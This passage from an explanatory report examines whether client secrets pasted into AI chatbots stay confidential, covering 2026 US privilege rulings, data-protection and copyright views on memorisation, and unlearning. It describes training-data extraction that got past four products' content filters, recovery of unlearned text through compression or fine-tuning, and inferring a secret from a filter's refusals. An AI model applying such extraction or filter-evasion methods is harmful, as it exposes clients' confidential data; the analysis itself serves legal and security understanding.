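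Accountants can also come under medical rules. HHS counts an accounting firm as a business associate if it sees patient information while working for a clinic. If the firm put the clinic's bills into a chatbot, the AI company would be its subcontractor and would need a matching agreement. German tax advisers have their own version of the lawyers' contract rules, in section 62a of the Tax Advisory Act.

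### Which profession has the clearest rule on training?

American tax preparers face a strict rule, even though it never mentions AI. It lets them use client information only to prepare returns, carries a criminal penalty and still applies after they remove clients' names. HIPAA's limits on identifiable records are fairly clear, but a supplier with permission to de-identify the records can train a model on the result. The ABA's opinion for lawyers directly addresses tools that learn from user input, but its advice depends on whether a tool is "self-learning", a label that fits current products poorly.

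American accountants doing work other than tax returns come closest to having no rule on whether an AI supplier may train on client data. Under their code, the test is whether the supplier will keep a client's figures confidential. A supplier could promise that, train on the figures and maintain that it had disclosed nothing. The interpretation on service providers does not settle whether training counts as disclosure.

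## Does using an AI tool waive legal privilege?

A client who discloses a privileged communication to an outsider usually waives the privilege, and an opponent can then demand to see the communication. If an AI provider counts as an outsider, pasting the settlement memo into a chatbot could entitle the employer's lawyer to read it, even if the memo never leaks.

American courts began ruling on this question in February 2026. Nearly all the cases involve people who used a chatbot on their own initiative, and most of the rulings concern work product protection, which is harder to lose than privilege. The rulings do not settle whether a lawyer waives privilege by pasting an already privileged document into a chatbot.

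### The *Heppner* documents

In 2025 Bradley Heppner, a company executive, learned that federal prosecutors were investigating him. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, he used Claude to prepare reports on how he might defend himself. A grand jury then charged him with defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million, and FBI agents seized about 31 documents from his home recording his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers claimed the documents were privileged, and the prosecutors agreed not to read them until a judge ruled.

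In *United States v. Heppner*, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled for the prosecutors on 10 February and published his reasons a week later (Rakoff, 2026). He believed that no American court had decided the question before. Privilege protects communications between a client and a lawyer that the client intended to keep confidential and did, and that serve to obtain or give legal advice. Rakoff found that the documents at issue lacked at least two of these three elements.

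Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff thought this was enough to defeat the privilege claim. Some commentators had compared typing into Claude to typing into an online word processor, which nobody regards as a conversation. Rakoff replied that using a word processor doesn't make a text privileged either. That is true, but a client's notes for a lawyer can be privileged even if the client types them into an online word processor. Rakoff distinguished Heppner's documents from such notes because Heppner had shared their contents with Claude first.

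Rakoff also found that the exchanges were not confidential, mainly because of Anthropic's privacy policy. He considered the third element, the purpose of the exchanges, a closer question. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude for the "express purpose of talking to counsel", but admitted they had not told him to. Rakoff therefore asked whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself. He noted that when prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it said it was not a lawyer. This is weak evidence of what Heppner wanted, since people often ask chatbots for advice despite such disclaimers. Rakoff also held that the documents did not become privileged when Heppner later gave them to his lawyers.

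Heppner's lawyers also mentioned in passing that some of what he typed had come from them. Rakoff answered in a footnote that even if this information was privileged, Heppner "waived the privilege" by giving it to Claude and Anthropic, just as if he had told any other outsider. Only that footnote finds a waiver, while the rest of the opinion explains why the documents were never privileged. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) rightly objects to commentary that takes the case to hold that any use of AI automatically waives privilege. But the settlement memo was privileged before anyone pasted it, so the footnote is the part of *Heppner* that most threatens its privilege.

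Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it "might arguably" have functioned like an agent covered by *United States v. Kovel* (1961). In that case, a federal appeals court held that privilege can cover what a client tells an accountant who helps the lawyer understand the client's affairs, much as it covers what a client tells an interpreter. But the exception is narrow, and in 1999 the same court refused to extend it to an investment banker who had given a lawyer useful information. A chatbot that suggests a negotiating plan resembles the banker more than the interpreter. Rakoff also made the remark while discussing the purpose of the exchanges, so a lawyer who directed a client to use Claude might still have to show that the exchanges were confidential.

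Work-product protection also failed, because Heppner's lawyers had not prepared or requested the documents and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy. Rakoff did not find that Heppner had waived this protection. He openly disagreed with a 2021 decision from the same district, which had held that work can be protected even if no lawyer directed it. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls this part of the ruling surprising.

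### What the privacy policy allowed

Rakoff cited the version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025) that took effect on 19 February 2025. That version gave users more protection than his summary suggests.

| Subject | Rakoff's description | The policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic uses inputs and outputs to "train" Claude | No training on them unless Anthropic's systems flag the conversation for safety review, the user reports it, or the user opts in |
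| Regulators | Anthropic may disclose data to "governmental regulatory authorities" | It may do so "as required by law", including in response to requests or to help investigations |
| Lawsuits | Anthropic may disclose data in connection with disputes or litigation, even without a subpoena | It may do so "when otherwise permitted or required by law" |

The description of training is wrong for an ordinary conversation under that policy and is closer to the opt-out terms that Anthropic introduced later in 2025. Rakoff dates Heppner's exchanges only to 2025, so some of them may have taken place under the newer terms, but Rakoff did not cite those terms.

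Rakoff's reasoning about lawsuits was stronger. The law permits companies to disclose many things it doesn't require them to disclose, so the qualification in the policy gave Heppner little protection. Rakoff also quoted Stein's January 2026 order in the *New York Times* case, in which Stein found that users have no substantial privacy interest in chats they voluntarily give OpenAI. But Stein was deciding whether OpenAI had to produce de-identified logs, and did not rule on whether a user's chat could be privileged.

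Correcting the mistake would not have helped Heppner, because his claim failed once Rakoff found that Claude was not a lawyer. But it could matter to a later client, since one who had turned training off would have a better argument than *Heppner* implies. A court that follows the footnote should therefore read the terms that applied on the day of the chat and check the user's settings.

### Tools, persons and email

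On the day Rakoff ruled against Heppner, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Sohyon Warner, who had no lawyer, was suing Gilbarco and Vontier over her employment. The companies demanded all information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. According to the law firm Proskauer, Patti called the demand a "fishing expedition" and found it irrelevant and disproportionate. He added that even if the material were relevant, it was Warner's work product.

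The companies argued that Warner had waived work-product protection by using ChatGPT. Patti answered that waiver requires disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands, and that generative AI programs are "tools, not persons", even if they have administrators in the background. He also agreed with Warner that the companies' theory would end work-product protection for work done in almost any modern drafting software. He did not examine OpenAI's terms, and according to McGuireWoods he did not address attorney-client privilege.

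The fullest reasoning on privacy came in March from a Colorado case, *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026). Archie Morgan was suing his former employer without a lawyer, and magistrate judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell considered whether work he had done with AI could be protected. She noted that the federal civil rule covers material prepared by a party, and that a 1970 amendment had extended it beyond lawyers' work. She distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case in which the defendant had acted apart from his lawyer, whereas Morgan was both party and advocate.

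She then compared AI services with email. Google can access millions of people's messages, yet few would conclude that Gmail users have given up all confidentiality. She cited *United States v. Warshak*, in which a federal appeals court held in 2010 that people can reasonably expect privacy in emails stored with a provider. She acknowledged that *Warshak* was about government searches, but drew from it the principle that sending information through another company's system does not forfeit all privacy. She thought the case for privacy might be even stronger for chatbots, because they encourage people to confide in them, and cited the Stanford study of AI companies' privacy policies in support.

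The comparison with email is a persuasive argument against the idea that involving any outside company destroys confidentiality. The argument about confiding is weaker. If users trust a chatbot without understanding what happens to their words, their trust shows that they expect privacy, but not that the expectation is reasonable. The Stanford study described training on consumer chats by default, which is a good reason to doubt that it is.

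Dominguez Braswell also thought it highly unlikely that an opponent would get such chats "absent some legal process to compel it". That is probably right, but the opponent in each of these cases was using legal process. Her point holds only because courts do not treat a demand in a lawsuit as evidence that the user had already disclosed the material.

Morgan still had to name any tool he had put the employer's confidential documents into, and the judge restricted his use of mainstream AI tools for those documents from then on. She trusted the same tools with his own strategy, which is protected under a different rule. Work-product protection survives unless material is likely to reach an adversary, while a protective order is meant to keep the other side's documents from anyone who doesn't need to see them.

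### Where the judges really disagree

Much of the conflict comes from the difference between privilege and work product. A judge could hold without contradiction that Warner's chats were not privileged, because no lawyer took part in them, but were still work product, because her opponents had never seen them.

Judges still disagree about how far to protect a represented client's own preparations. Rakoff would protect them only if they were done for the lawyer or would reveal the lawyer's thinking. Judges who rely on the wording of the federal civil rule would protect more. Heppner also cited a separate criminal rule that shields a defendant's own documents from pretrial discovery. Rakoff found that rule irrelevant because the FBI had seized the documents under a search warrant.

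The judges also disagree about how to treat the AI provider. Rakoff treated Anthropic like any other outsider. Dominguez Braswell accepted that a third party receives the text, but thought users could still reasonably expect some confidentiality. Patti hardly regarded using ChatGPT as disclosure to anyone. A court that applied Dominguez Braswell's or Patti's view to privilege would have to reject Rakoff's footnote. Neither of them needed to go that far, because an AI company isn't the user's adversary in the lawsuit.

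Legal commentators also disagree on this point. In the title of an April 2026 article, Bridget Mary McCormack and Shlomo Klapper say that "the machine isn't the interlocutor" and that *Heppner* gets privilege wrong. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling against their criticism.

Whether papers in a filing cabinet at another company's office are confidential depends on who holds the keys and what they have promised. Text sent to an AI provider seems similar, so whether the software resembles a person seems the wrong thing to argue about. The administrators in the background whom Patti mentioned are therefore more important than he allowed, since a provider's staff may read flagged chats. But Rakoff's approach goes too far if it treats sending text to a provider as telling a stranger even when the provider has promised by contract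 to keep it secret.

### Rulings since *Heppner*

Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* counts at least eight American opinions in roughly four months, beginning with *Heppner*. No appeals court had reviewed any of them when the firm wrote, so none bound other courts. A criminal defendant usually cannot appeal a ruling like Rakoff's until after a conviction.

| Ruling (2026) | Who used the tool | Protection at issue | Result |
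|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner*, New York, February | Defendant with lawyers, who had not directed him to use it | Privilege and work product | Neither applied |
| *Warner*, Michigan, February | Plaintiff with no lawyer | Work product | Protected |
| *Morgan*, Colorado, March | Plaintiff with no lawyer | Work product | Available, but not for the tool's name |
| *Tate*, Texas state court, June | A company's representative | Work product under Texas rules | Most chats protected |
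| *Assini*, New York state court, June | Defendant with no lawyer | State protection for trial preparation | Judge quashed subpoena to OpenAI |
| *Fontainebleau*, Florida, October | A defendant | Work product | Possible, with evidence for each document |

In the Texas case, Kris Tate used ChatGPT to work through a business dispute. According to the legal news site Texas Lawbook, Judge Grant Dorfman read the conversations privately and then let Tate's company withhold most of them. The company still had to identify every document from the other side that it had shared with ChatGPT. The law firm Ogletree reports that Dorfman said he disagreed with *Heppner*, but that he relied on a different standard in the Texas rules. He therefore only partly rejected Rakoff's reasoning.

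A day later, in *Assini v Hayward*, a New York judge quashed a subpoena that would have required OpenAI to hand over John Recchio's prompts, uploads and answers relating to a lawsuit in which he was defending himself (Fischer, 2026). Fischer found *Morgan* persuasive. New York's protection covers only material prepared solely for litigation, and she did not check whether each chat qualified. Her decision still helps users because it suggests that an opponent cannot avoid the protection by requesting the chats from the AI company. The decision also depended on Recchio knowing about the subpoena and objecting.

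Baker Donelson argues that the crucial distinction is whether the user is both the party and the advocate. That explains *Warner*, *Morgan* and *Assini*, but it fits *Tate* less well, because Tate acted for a company. The Florida ruling weakens the argument further. A tracker by the law firm Crowell (2026) reports that on 21 October the court accepted that work-product protection can cover material prepared with AI even if no lawyer directed the work. But the court refused to protect all of the defendant Shmuley Boteach's communications with AI tools, as he had sought, and required evidence that he had prepared each document in anticipation of litigation.

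Judges have been less willing to protect other uses. In *Jones v. Delta Air Lines*, a plaintiff with no lawyer kept ChatGPT open while the other side questioned her under oath, and claimed attorney-client privilege when asked whether she was typing the questions into it. The court told her there was no privilege without an attorney. According to Baker Donelson, the court in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil* ordered an expert witness's prompts to be handed over because they were part of her method. A lawyer might therefore expose part of the settlement memo by giving it to an expert who puts it into a chatbot.

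The issue is spreading beyond the United States. Jacklin-Levin (2026) writes in *Watch out for AI’s potential impact on legal privilege* that it has arisen in South African and, particularly, British courts. Gil (2026) contrasts the New York and Texas decisions in the Hebrew article *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?* and expects the dispute to reach Israel soon.

### The English remark about the public domain

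The best-known English statement on this question comes from a case about invented citations. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Lindsley, Keith and Blundell, 2026), where "UK" is an anonymised appellant, the judges questioned an immigration adviser, Tahir Mohammed, about a court decision he had cited that did not exist. Mohammed told them that he had also pasted emails he had drafted to clients into ChatGPT to improve the wording, and uploaded decision letters from the Home Office, the immigration ministry, to get summaries for clients. He accepted that this was a data breach and promised to tell the clients and his regulators.

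The judges said that putting such letters into "an open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them in the public domain, breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. Nobody in the case was claiming privilege or trying to obtain the letters. The judges had to decide whether to refer Mohammed to a regulator over the false citation, and did not because he had already reported himself. The remark therefore had no effect on the result and does not bind later courts. But the judges repeated it among their general conclusions and in the headnote, where it covers confidential documents of any kind.

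The remark is useful as a warning. Many immigration clients are vulnerable, and a file may contain details that could endanger an asylum seeker. Mohammed gave clients' material to a company without asking the clients, and apparently without considering the terms. If the company was free to use the text for its own purposes, a court could reasonably doubt that the text was still confidential, and privilege requires confidentiality.

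The judges' view that giving the text to OpenAI waived privilege is hard to defend as a statement of law. English law lets a client share a privileged document with an outsider in confidence and still withhold it from everyone else. The judges should therefore have asked what OpenAI had promised to do with the text. The Home Office letters were never privileged, because they came from the other side, but Mohammed's emails explaining them could be privileged because they contained legal advice.

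The judges also misused "open source", which describes software whose code anyone may inspect and reuse. ChatGPT is not open source, and the judges probably meant a consumer service. A solicitor who took their wording literally would avoid one of the safest options, because a firm can run an openly available model on its own computers without sending client material to anyone.

Their confidence in closed tools has the same problem. They recommended Microsoft Copilot for summaries, apparently without distinguishing between its versions. In 2025, Microsoft appeared to train on the consumer version's chats by default, and a fault in the business version later made it summarise emails marked confidential. A later court could keep the warning but base it on the provider's terms rather than on labels such as "closed".

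### When the lawyer pastes the memo

The settlement memo has two protections that Heppner's documents lacked. It was privileged from the start because it records a client's confidential instructions to her lawyer. It also meets even Rakoff's narrow test for work product because the lawyer wrote it for a lawsuit. The only remaining question is whether sending it to the provider waived either protection.

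Work-product protection would very probably survive, because the provider is not the employer and a memo pasted once is unlikely to reach the employer through training. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a California copyright case in which the plaintiffs had tested ChatGPT before suing, the court held that prompts written by lawyers can reveal their thinking. Haynes Boone's *Generative AI in Litigation* places this decision between *Heppner* and *Warner*. So even if the lawyer had waived privilege, the employer's lawyer would probably still be unable to obtain the memo. A lawyer advising on a company merger could not rely on work-product protection if nobody expected a lawsuit.

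Privilege is less certain, and the type of account matters. With a business service that does not train on inputs, the lawyer can compare the provider to a copying service or an online storage company. The dispute in *Harleysville* was about the open link to the insurer's folder, not the decision to keep files with Box. Anthropic's privacy policy, which Rakoff relied on, does not apply to data the company processes for business customers. The lawyer also does not need to present the model as a *Kovel* expert, because she is using it as office equipment for her own work. Clients do not usually lose privilege when their lawyers use equipment that other companies run.

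If she had used a consumer account with training switched on, the employer's lawyer could cite the footnote in *Heppner* directly. She could answer with *Morgan*, but that ruling concerns work product. A court could also hold, as Wisconsin's highest court did in *Sampson*, that a lawyer's mistake does not waive the client's privilege. Most other states would probably treat the lawyer as the client's agent, so her mistake would bind the client.

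None of the rulings settles even the easier version of this case, in which a party who has a lawyer uses a business AI service at the lawyer's direction. The National Law Review identifies this as the most important unresolved question. Courts will probably uphold privilege here, because denying it would also threaten privilege for email, online storage and much of the writing software lawyers now use.

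### If the memo later leaks through a model

Suppose the provider trains a model on the memo and, a year later, the employer's lawyer asks a chatbot about the dispute and gets the $400,000 figure in the memo's words. The lawyer who gave the memo to the provider did so deliberately, but she did not intend to disclose it to the employer's lawyer.

Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), on inadvertent disclosure, does not cover client material revealed in a commercial chatbot's answer, because the disclosure was not made in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency. The lawyer would have to rely on state law or earlier court decisions. Many courts apply much the same test as the federal rule, as Jones did in *Harleysville*: whether the disclosure was inadvertent, whether the precautions were reasonable, and whether the holder acted promptly to correct it.

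The employer's lawyer would argue that the disclosure was not inadvertent, since his opponent chose to paste the memo. She could reply that she chose to have a computer process it, not to publish it, just as the investigator in *Harleysville* put the claims file in a folder without meaning to show it to the other side. Her reply is good if she believed that the service would not train on the memo, but much weaker if she had notice from the terms that it would.

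Her precautions would probably decide the matter. She has a strong argument if she checked the contract and the provider promised not to train on her text, even if it broke that promise. Her argument is weak if she used a free account on its default settings, and the employer's lawyer would point out that she could easily have deleted the figure. She could answer with the research on memorisation, which suggests that a model will rarely reproduce a document that appeared only once in its training data. Precautions can be reasonable without covering very unlikely events, but the evidence comes mainly from open models, and she could not say how likely a leak was from the one she used.

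Correcting the disclosure would be difficult. The insurer in *Harleysville* could at least close the folder, but the lawyer could not retrieve the memo from a finished model. She could demand that the provider block the text and that the employer's lawyer stop using it, but she would first have to find out about the leak. The ABA's model rules require a lawyer who receives a document evidently sent by mistake to notify the sender, but the employer's lawyer might argue that nobody had sent him anything.

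A federal judge can reduce some of this uncertainty in advance by ordering, under Rule 502(d), that disclosures connected with the lawsuit do not waive privilege. The order also applies in other federal and state proceedings. If the woman's case were in federal court, her lawyer could ask for an order that expressly covered AI tools. Courts have not tested whether a leak through a model a year later would still be connected with the lawsuit.

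Claiming privilege after such a leak could itself do harm. The employer's lawyer may suspect that the chatbot invented the figure. If the woman's lawyer demands that he stop using it because it comes from a privileged memo, she confirms that it is genuine. She could instead object to the use of any text presented as her advice, without admitting that the memo exists, but he might still infer that the figure is real. Even if a judge barred him from using the memo in court, he would still know the figure when he next made an offer.

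## Does a trained model hold the secret, and can it be deleted?

A lawyer who suspects that a provider has trained a model on her client's memo will want the memo deleted from the model, but asking for that assumes the model contains it. No court is known to have decided whether a model can contain a client's secret. Judges and regulators have considered similar questions in data protection and copyright, and they disagree in both fields.

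### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data in some circumstances. In July 2024 Hamburg's data-protection authority concluded that this right does not apply to a language model, because in its view the weights contain no personal data.

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) found nothing in a model's weights that relates to a particular person, which is the reason the EU's Court of Justice has given for treating exam answers and vehicle numbers as personal data. In the paper's example, "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"), software splits the name into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which identifies anyone. The weights record only that "ller" often follows "Mü" in certain contexts.

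The authority knew that researchers had extracted personal details from fine-tuned models. It replied that EU law considers only means of identification that are lawful and do not take disproportionate effort, while these attacks need expertise and may be illegal in Germany. One research team had put the cost of an attack at $200. The authority objected that this covered only the 25 million queries, not the skilled work or the comparison with nine terabytes of training data.

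The argument about fragments would also imply that a word-processor file can't contain Mia Müller's name, because none of the file's ones and zeros identifies her. The argument about effort is stronger, but later experiments have weakened it. Ronaghi and colleagues took a model trained on family doctors' notes and gave it the facts in an appointment reminder. The model copied passages from the patient's real records. A patient's wife could recognise such passages without nine terabytes of data, and an employer who could save half a million dollars might consider even substantial effort proportionate.

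In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. Under its Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024), such a model is anonymous only if the likelihood that anyone could extract the data directly and the likelihood that queries would produce them, even by accident, are both insignificant, taking into account all the means that people are reasonably likely to use.

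According to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, the organisation responsible for the data has to show this with evidence. The law firm CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* adds that the assessment should consider unintended reuse or disclosure of the model. A hospital therefore could not rely only on its own staff behaving well if someone might copy the weights.

The Swiss law firm VISCHER takes a position between the two. In *Language models with and without personal data*, it argues that whether a model holds personal data depends on whether anyone using it in a given application is reasonably likely to enter a prompt that identifies a person. On this view, the same model might hold personal data in a clinic where staff routinely type patients' names, but not in a company that uses it to sort invoices.

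The board's opinion carries more weight than Hamburg's paper, which the authority offered as a contribution to debate. But the opinion does not fully settle the case of the family doctor's note. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* points out that the opinion does not cover special-category data, which include health data.

### Copyright

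In November 2025 two European courts considered whether a model contains the works it was trained on. In Munich, the music collecting society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. OpenAI accepted that it had trained on them. With web search off, GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?", and it had produced recognisable versions.

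OpenAI argued that users can provoke almost any output. To show this, the company wrote a riddle of 13 small tasks whose answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this helped GEMA, which had asked plain questions unlike the riddle. They also ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex.

LG München I's judgment *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) treats the memorised lyrics as copies inside the model. German law counts any physical fixation of a work as a copy if people can perceive the work from it, even indirectly through a device. An MP3 file qualifies even though it discards part of the recording. The judges therefore did not need to know how memorisation works or which weights hold a song. They added that a copy can exist even if only someone with full access to the weights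 could retrieve it.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Förster (2026) reports that OpenAI's appeal was still pending in April 2026 and that some German legal scholars agree with the court about copies in the model. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the judges also pointed to a Hungarian case, C-250/25, in which the EU's Court of Justice was expected to clarify the law.

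A week before the Munich ruling, the English High Court reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, holding that the image-generation model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the picture agency's photographs. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* quotes the judgment's description of the evidence, which was that the weights do not directly store the pixels of billions of training images and that one image has only a limited effect on them. In December 2025, the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal.

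The same Munich court repeated its view in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. Suno argued that its model was far too small to store its training data. In LG München I (2026), the judges called this irrelevant, because the case was about six songs and GEMA had never claimed that the model stored everything. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article in a journalists' union magazine, describes the ruling as directly contradicting *Getty*.

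The English and Munich rulings may conflict less than they appear to. The English evidence was about what training does with a typical image, while the Munich judges considered particular songs that the models could reproduce. A model can store nearly all of a few works and almost nothing of most others. An English court could therefore distinguish *Getty* if it had proof that a model had memorised a particular work, although it would still have to accept that weights can be a copy.

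Lemley and Cooper start from this unevenness in *Probabilistic "Copies"*. They wrote that no American court had decided the question, and predicted that courts would find a copy only where the work is easy to extract. Llama 3.1 70B can produce nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from a short opening, so a court would probably find that the model contains a copy of it. The same procedure recovered nothing from the novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data.

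It is hard to say whether a model contains a copy of a work that it outputs only after hundreds or thousands of tries. Lemley and Cooper compare the model to Microsoft Word, which can produce any book but contains none, because the user supplies all the words. They conclude that a work which takes thousands of attempts to extract is probably not a copy under US law, even though the model has memorised it in the technical sense, but they find this result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley used to represent AI companies in some of the lawsuits they discuss, though he had no clients when the article appeared.

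| Position | Field | When does a model contain the text? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Commissioner, 2024 | Data protection | Never, as far as personal data are concerned | Discussion paper |
| EDPB, 2024 | Data protection | Unless the chance of recovering personal data is insignificant | Opinion |
| *Getty*, 2025 | English copyright | Not in the image model at issue | High Court ruling |
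| LG München I, 2025 | German copyright | When the weights allow someone to reproduce it, even with difficulty | Under appeal in April 2026 |
| *Probabilistic "Copies"*, 2026 | US copyright | When it is easy to extract | Academic argument |

### Does the reasoning carry over to secrecy?

Copyright protects wording, not facts. If a chatbot's output paraphrases the memo and reveals to the employer's lawyer that the woman would settle for $400,000, it probably infringes nobody's copyright, but it discloses the most valuable fact in the memo. On the Munich court's approach, a copy in the weights can infringe copyright even if nobody retrieves it, while a client mainly cares about who could learn her secret.

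The comparison with Microsoft Word also leads to the wrong answer here. The employer's lawyer already knows the parties, the job and the dispute, and could type all of it into the prompt. The model would then add only a single number, which is a trivial share of the text but all the information he wants.

A client would also struggle to prove her case the way GEMA did. OpenAI admitted training on the lyrics, and they were too long for the model's output to have matched them by chance. She would probably have neither an admission nor a passage long enough to rule out chance.

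The board's test for data protection is a better fit, because it depends on whether someone could realistically recover the information. A lawyer's duty to make reasonable efforts also depends partly on how likely a leak is. But data-protection law covers information about people, so a company's takeover plan may fall outside it.

Even if the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information is right about the weights, the lawyer who pasted the memo is not excused. Under German criminal law, for instance, giving a secret to an outside provider is already a disclosure, and it is lawful only under certain conditions. The Commissioner's own *Checklist for the use of LLM-based chatbots* (2023) warns that providers' training on users' inputs puts confidential data and business secrets at risk.

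### Training again without the document

Contracts often require a supplier to return or destroy a client's files when the work ends. A supplier that follows Hamburg's view may delete the files, keep a model trained on them and certify that it has destroyed everything. A client who wants this duty to cover the model too needs a contract that mentions trained models.

The most reliable way to remove a document's influence is to delete the document from the training data, go back to a version of the model saved before it was trained on the document, and repeat the later training. This works only if the developer finds every copy of the document and every other document that repeats the $400,000 figure.

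A provider is unlikely to repeat months of training to remove one memo. The models most likely to repeat a client's document are those that a law firm or hospital has fine-tuned on its own files. These are much easier to retrain, because fine-tuning costs far less than the original training and the firm can start again from the model it first downloaded. A hospital would therefore find it harder than a chatbot company to argue that destroying the information is not feasible, an argument that the standard American contract for patient records allows.

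### Unlearning

Developers have tried approximate unlearning as a way to avoid full retraining. In one common method, the developer reverses the usual training step, adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less probable. The developer also trains the model on other text to preserve its general abilities.

Deleting a memorised passage is hard because even the people who build a model usually cannot tell which weights encode it. *Probabilistic "Copies"* describes complete removal as very difficult and perhaps impossible, and warns that attempts can damage other parts of the model.

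Experiments have repeatedly recovered text and facts that unlearning had appeared to remove. In 2025 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearned models after compressing them by storing each weight less precisely, a routine step that makes models cheaper to run. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve general abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before compression and 83% after compression to four bits per weight.

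Rounding explains the result. A four-bit weight can take only 16 values. If those values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, both numbers round to 0.4, so compression undoes the change. Unlearning that preserves a model's abilities tends to make small changes, which rounding can easily erase.

Further training can also bring text back. Shengyuan Hu and colleagues, also in 2025, took models that had supposedly unlearned the *Harry Potter* books and trained them on general reference material about the series. The models then reproduced memorised passages word for word, although that material did not contain them. In an earlier experiment, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning had targeted. This restored 88% of the original accuracy on other targeted facts that they had left out of the retraining.

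An ordinary chatbot user cannot compress or retrain the provider's model, but anyone can do both to a model whose weights are public. Some companies also let customers fine-tune commercial models, and Liu and colleagues did this in their book experiments. The models they used had not been through unlearning, but the experiments show that fine-tuning can sometimes let a customer extract text that a product normally does not output.

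These experiments mostly used famous books and widely known facts. A memo that appeared once in training would leave a much weaker trace, which might be easier to remove. But checking that the removal had worked would be harder, because the model would rarely have produced the memo even beforehand.

### Blocking the output

A provider can also leave the model unchanged and filter its output. The filter compares each answer with a list of forbidden passages and blocks any answer that contains a match. Hamburg's data protection authority recommends filters against extraction, even though it doubts that the weights contain personal data.

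*Probabilistic "Copies"* reports that the researchers who extracted books from four commercial products got past the content filters in all four. A filter that looks for exact wording also misses paraphrases, and the settlement figure can be revealed in any wording. The provider could block every mention of $400,000, but that would also block many harmless answers about house prices and salaries.

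A narrower filter could reveal the secret by itself. Suppose it blocks $400,000 only in answers about this woman's dispute. The employer's lawyer asks whether she would accept $350,000, $400,000 or $450,000, and the chatbot discusses every figure except $400,000. He learns her figure from the refusal, without seeing the memo.

Whether blocking counts as deletion depends on the field of law. Lemley and Cooper think that strong filters might persuade an American court to treat an inaccessible copy as too trivial to infringe. In the Suno case, GEMA argued that filters only prevent the output and leave the copy in the model. The Munich judges' view supports that argument, because they accepted that a copy can exist even when only full access to the weights reveals it. Under the EDPB's opinion, a filter could help a model pass the test about queries, but it would not stop someone who had the weights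 from extracting the data directly.

### Deleted from the logs, still in the model

Suppose the lawyer pastes the settlement memo into a consumer account in October, with training switched on. The provider trains a new model in November. In December she deletes the chat, and the provider promises to erase it within the usual 30 days.

She should first ask whether a separate copy of the memo remains in the training data, where a provider may keep it for years. Removing that copy would not change November's model, but it would keep the memo out of the next one.

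She could then ask the provider to test the November model by giving it the beginning of the memo and comparing the probability of $400,000 with that of other round figures. If the probability of $400,000 was no higher than in a similar model that had not seen the memo, that would be good evidence that there was little to remove. But the provider would need the memo to run the test, and it has just promised to delete it. The lawyer would have to send the secret again, or supply a version with the names changed, which might not reveal what the model had memorised. Unlearning and filtering create the same problem, because the provider has to know what to remove or block.

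If she and her client were in Germany, the client could ask the provider to erase her own personal data. In Hamburg's view, the request would cover the chat and future answers but not the model. In the board's view, the provider would have to show that the chance of recovering her data was insignificant. It could probably show this for a memo pasted once, if it was willing to run the tests. A copyright claim would help little unless someone had extracted the memo's wording from the model.

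If the test found a strong trace, the provider would probably add a filter and wait for a newer model to replace this one. That might be enough for the settlement memo, because providers retire models fairly quickly (OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from its chatbot in Germany in April 2025) and the figure loses most of its value once the case settles. The family doctor's patient could not rely on this. His relapse would stay sensitive for the rest of his life, so the filter would have to work for as long as anyone kept a copy of the weights.

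## Which technical safeguards work, and how well?

Removing a memo from a trained model is difficult and hard to verify, so most of the protection has to come before training. Giving the AI service less client material helps against all four dangers: storage by the provider, memorisation, leaks to other users or matters, and court demands. The other safeguards address fewer of these dangers, though some are very effective against the ones they address.

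### Taking the secret out of the text

Redaction can remove the secret, as when the lawyer deletes the $400,000 from her memo, or hide whose secret it is. The family doctor has to hide the patient's identity, because the specialist needs to know about the relapse.

Software finds most identifying details, but rarely all of them. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, tested eight language models and two purpose-built tools on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston. The purpose-built tools found 76% and 80% of the identifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which best balanced finding identifiers against deleting too much, found 96% but still missed 211, about two per note. The test slightly disadvantaged one of the purpose-built tools, which normally works from a list of each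 patient's known details and did not have it here.

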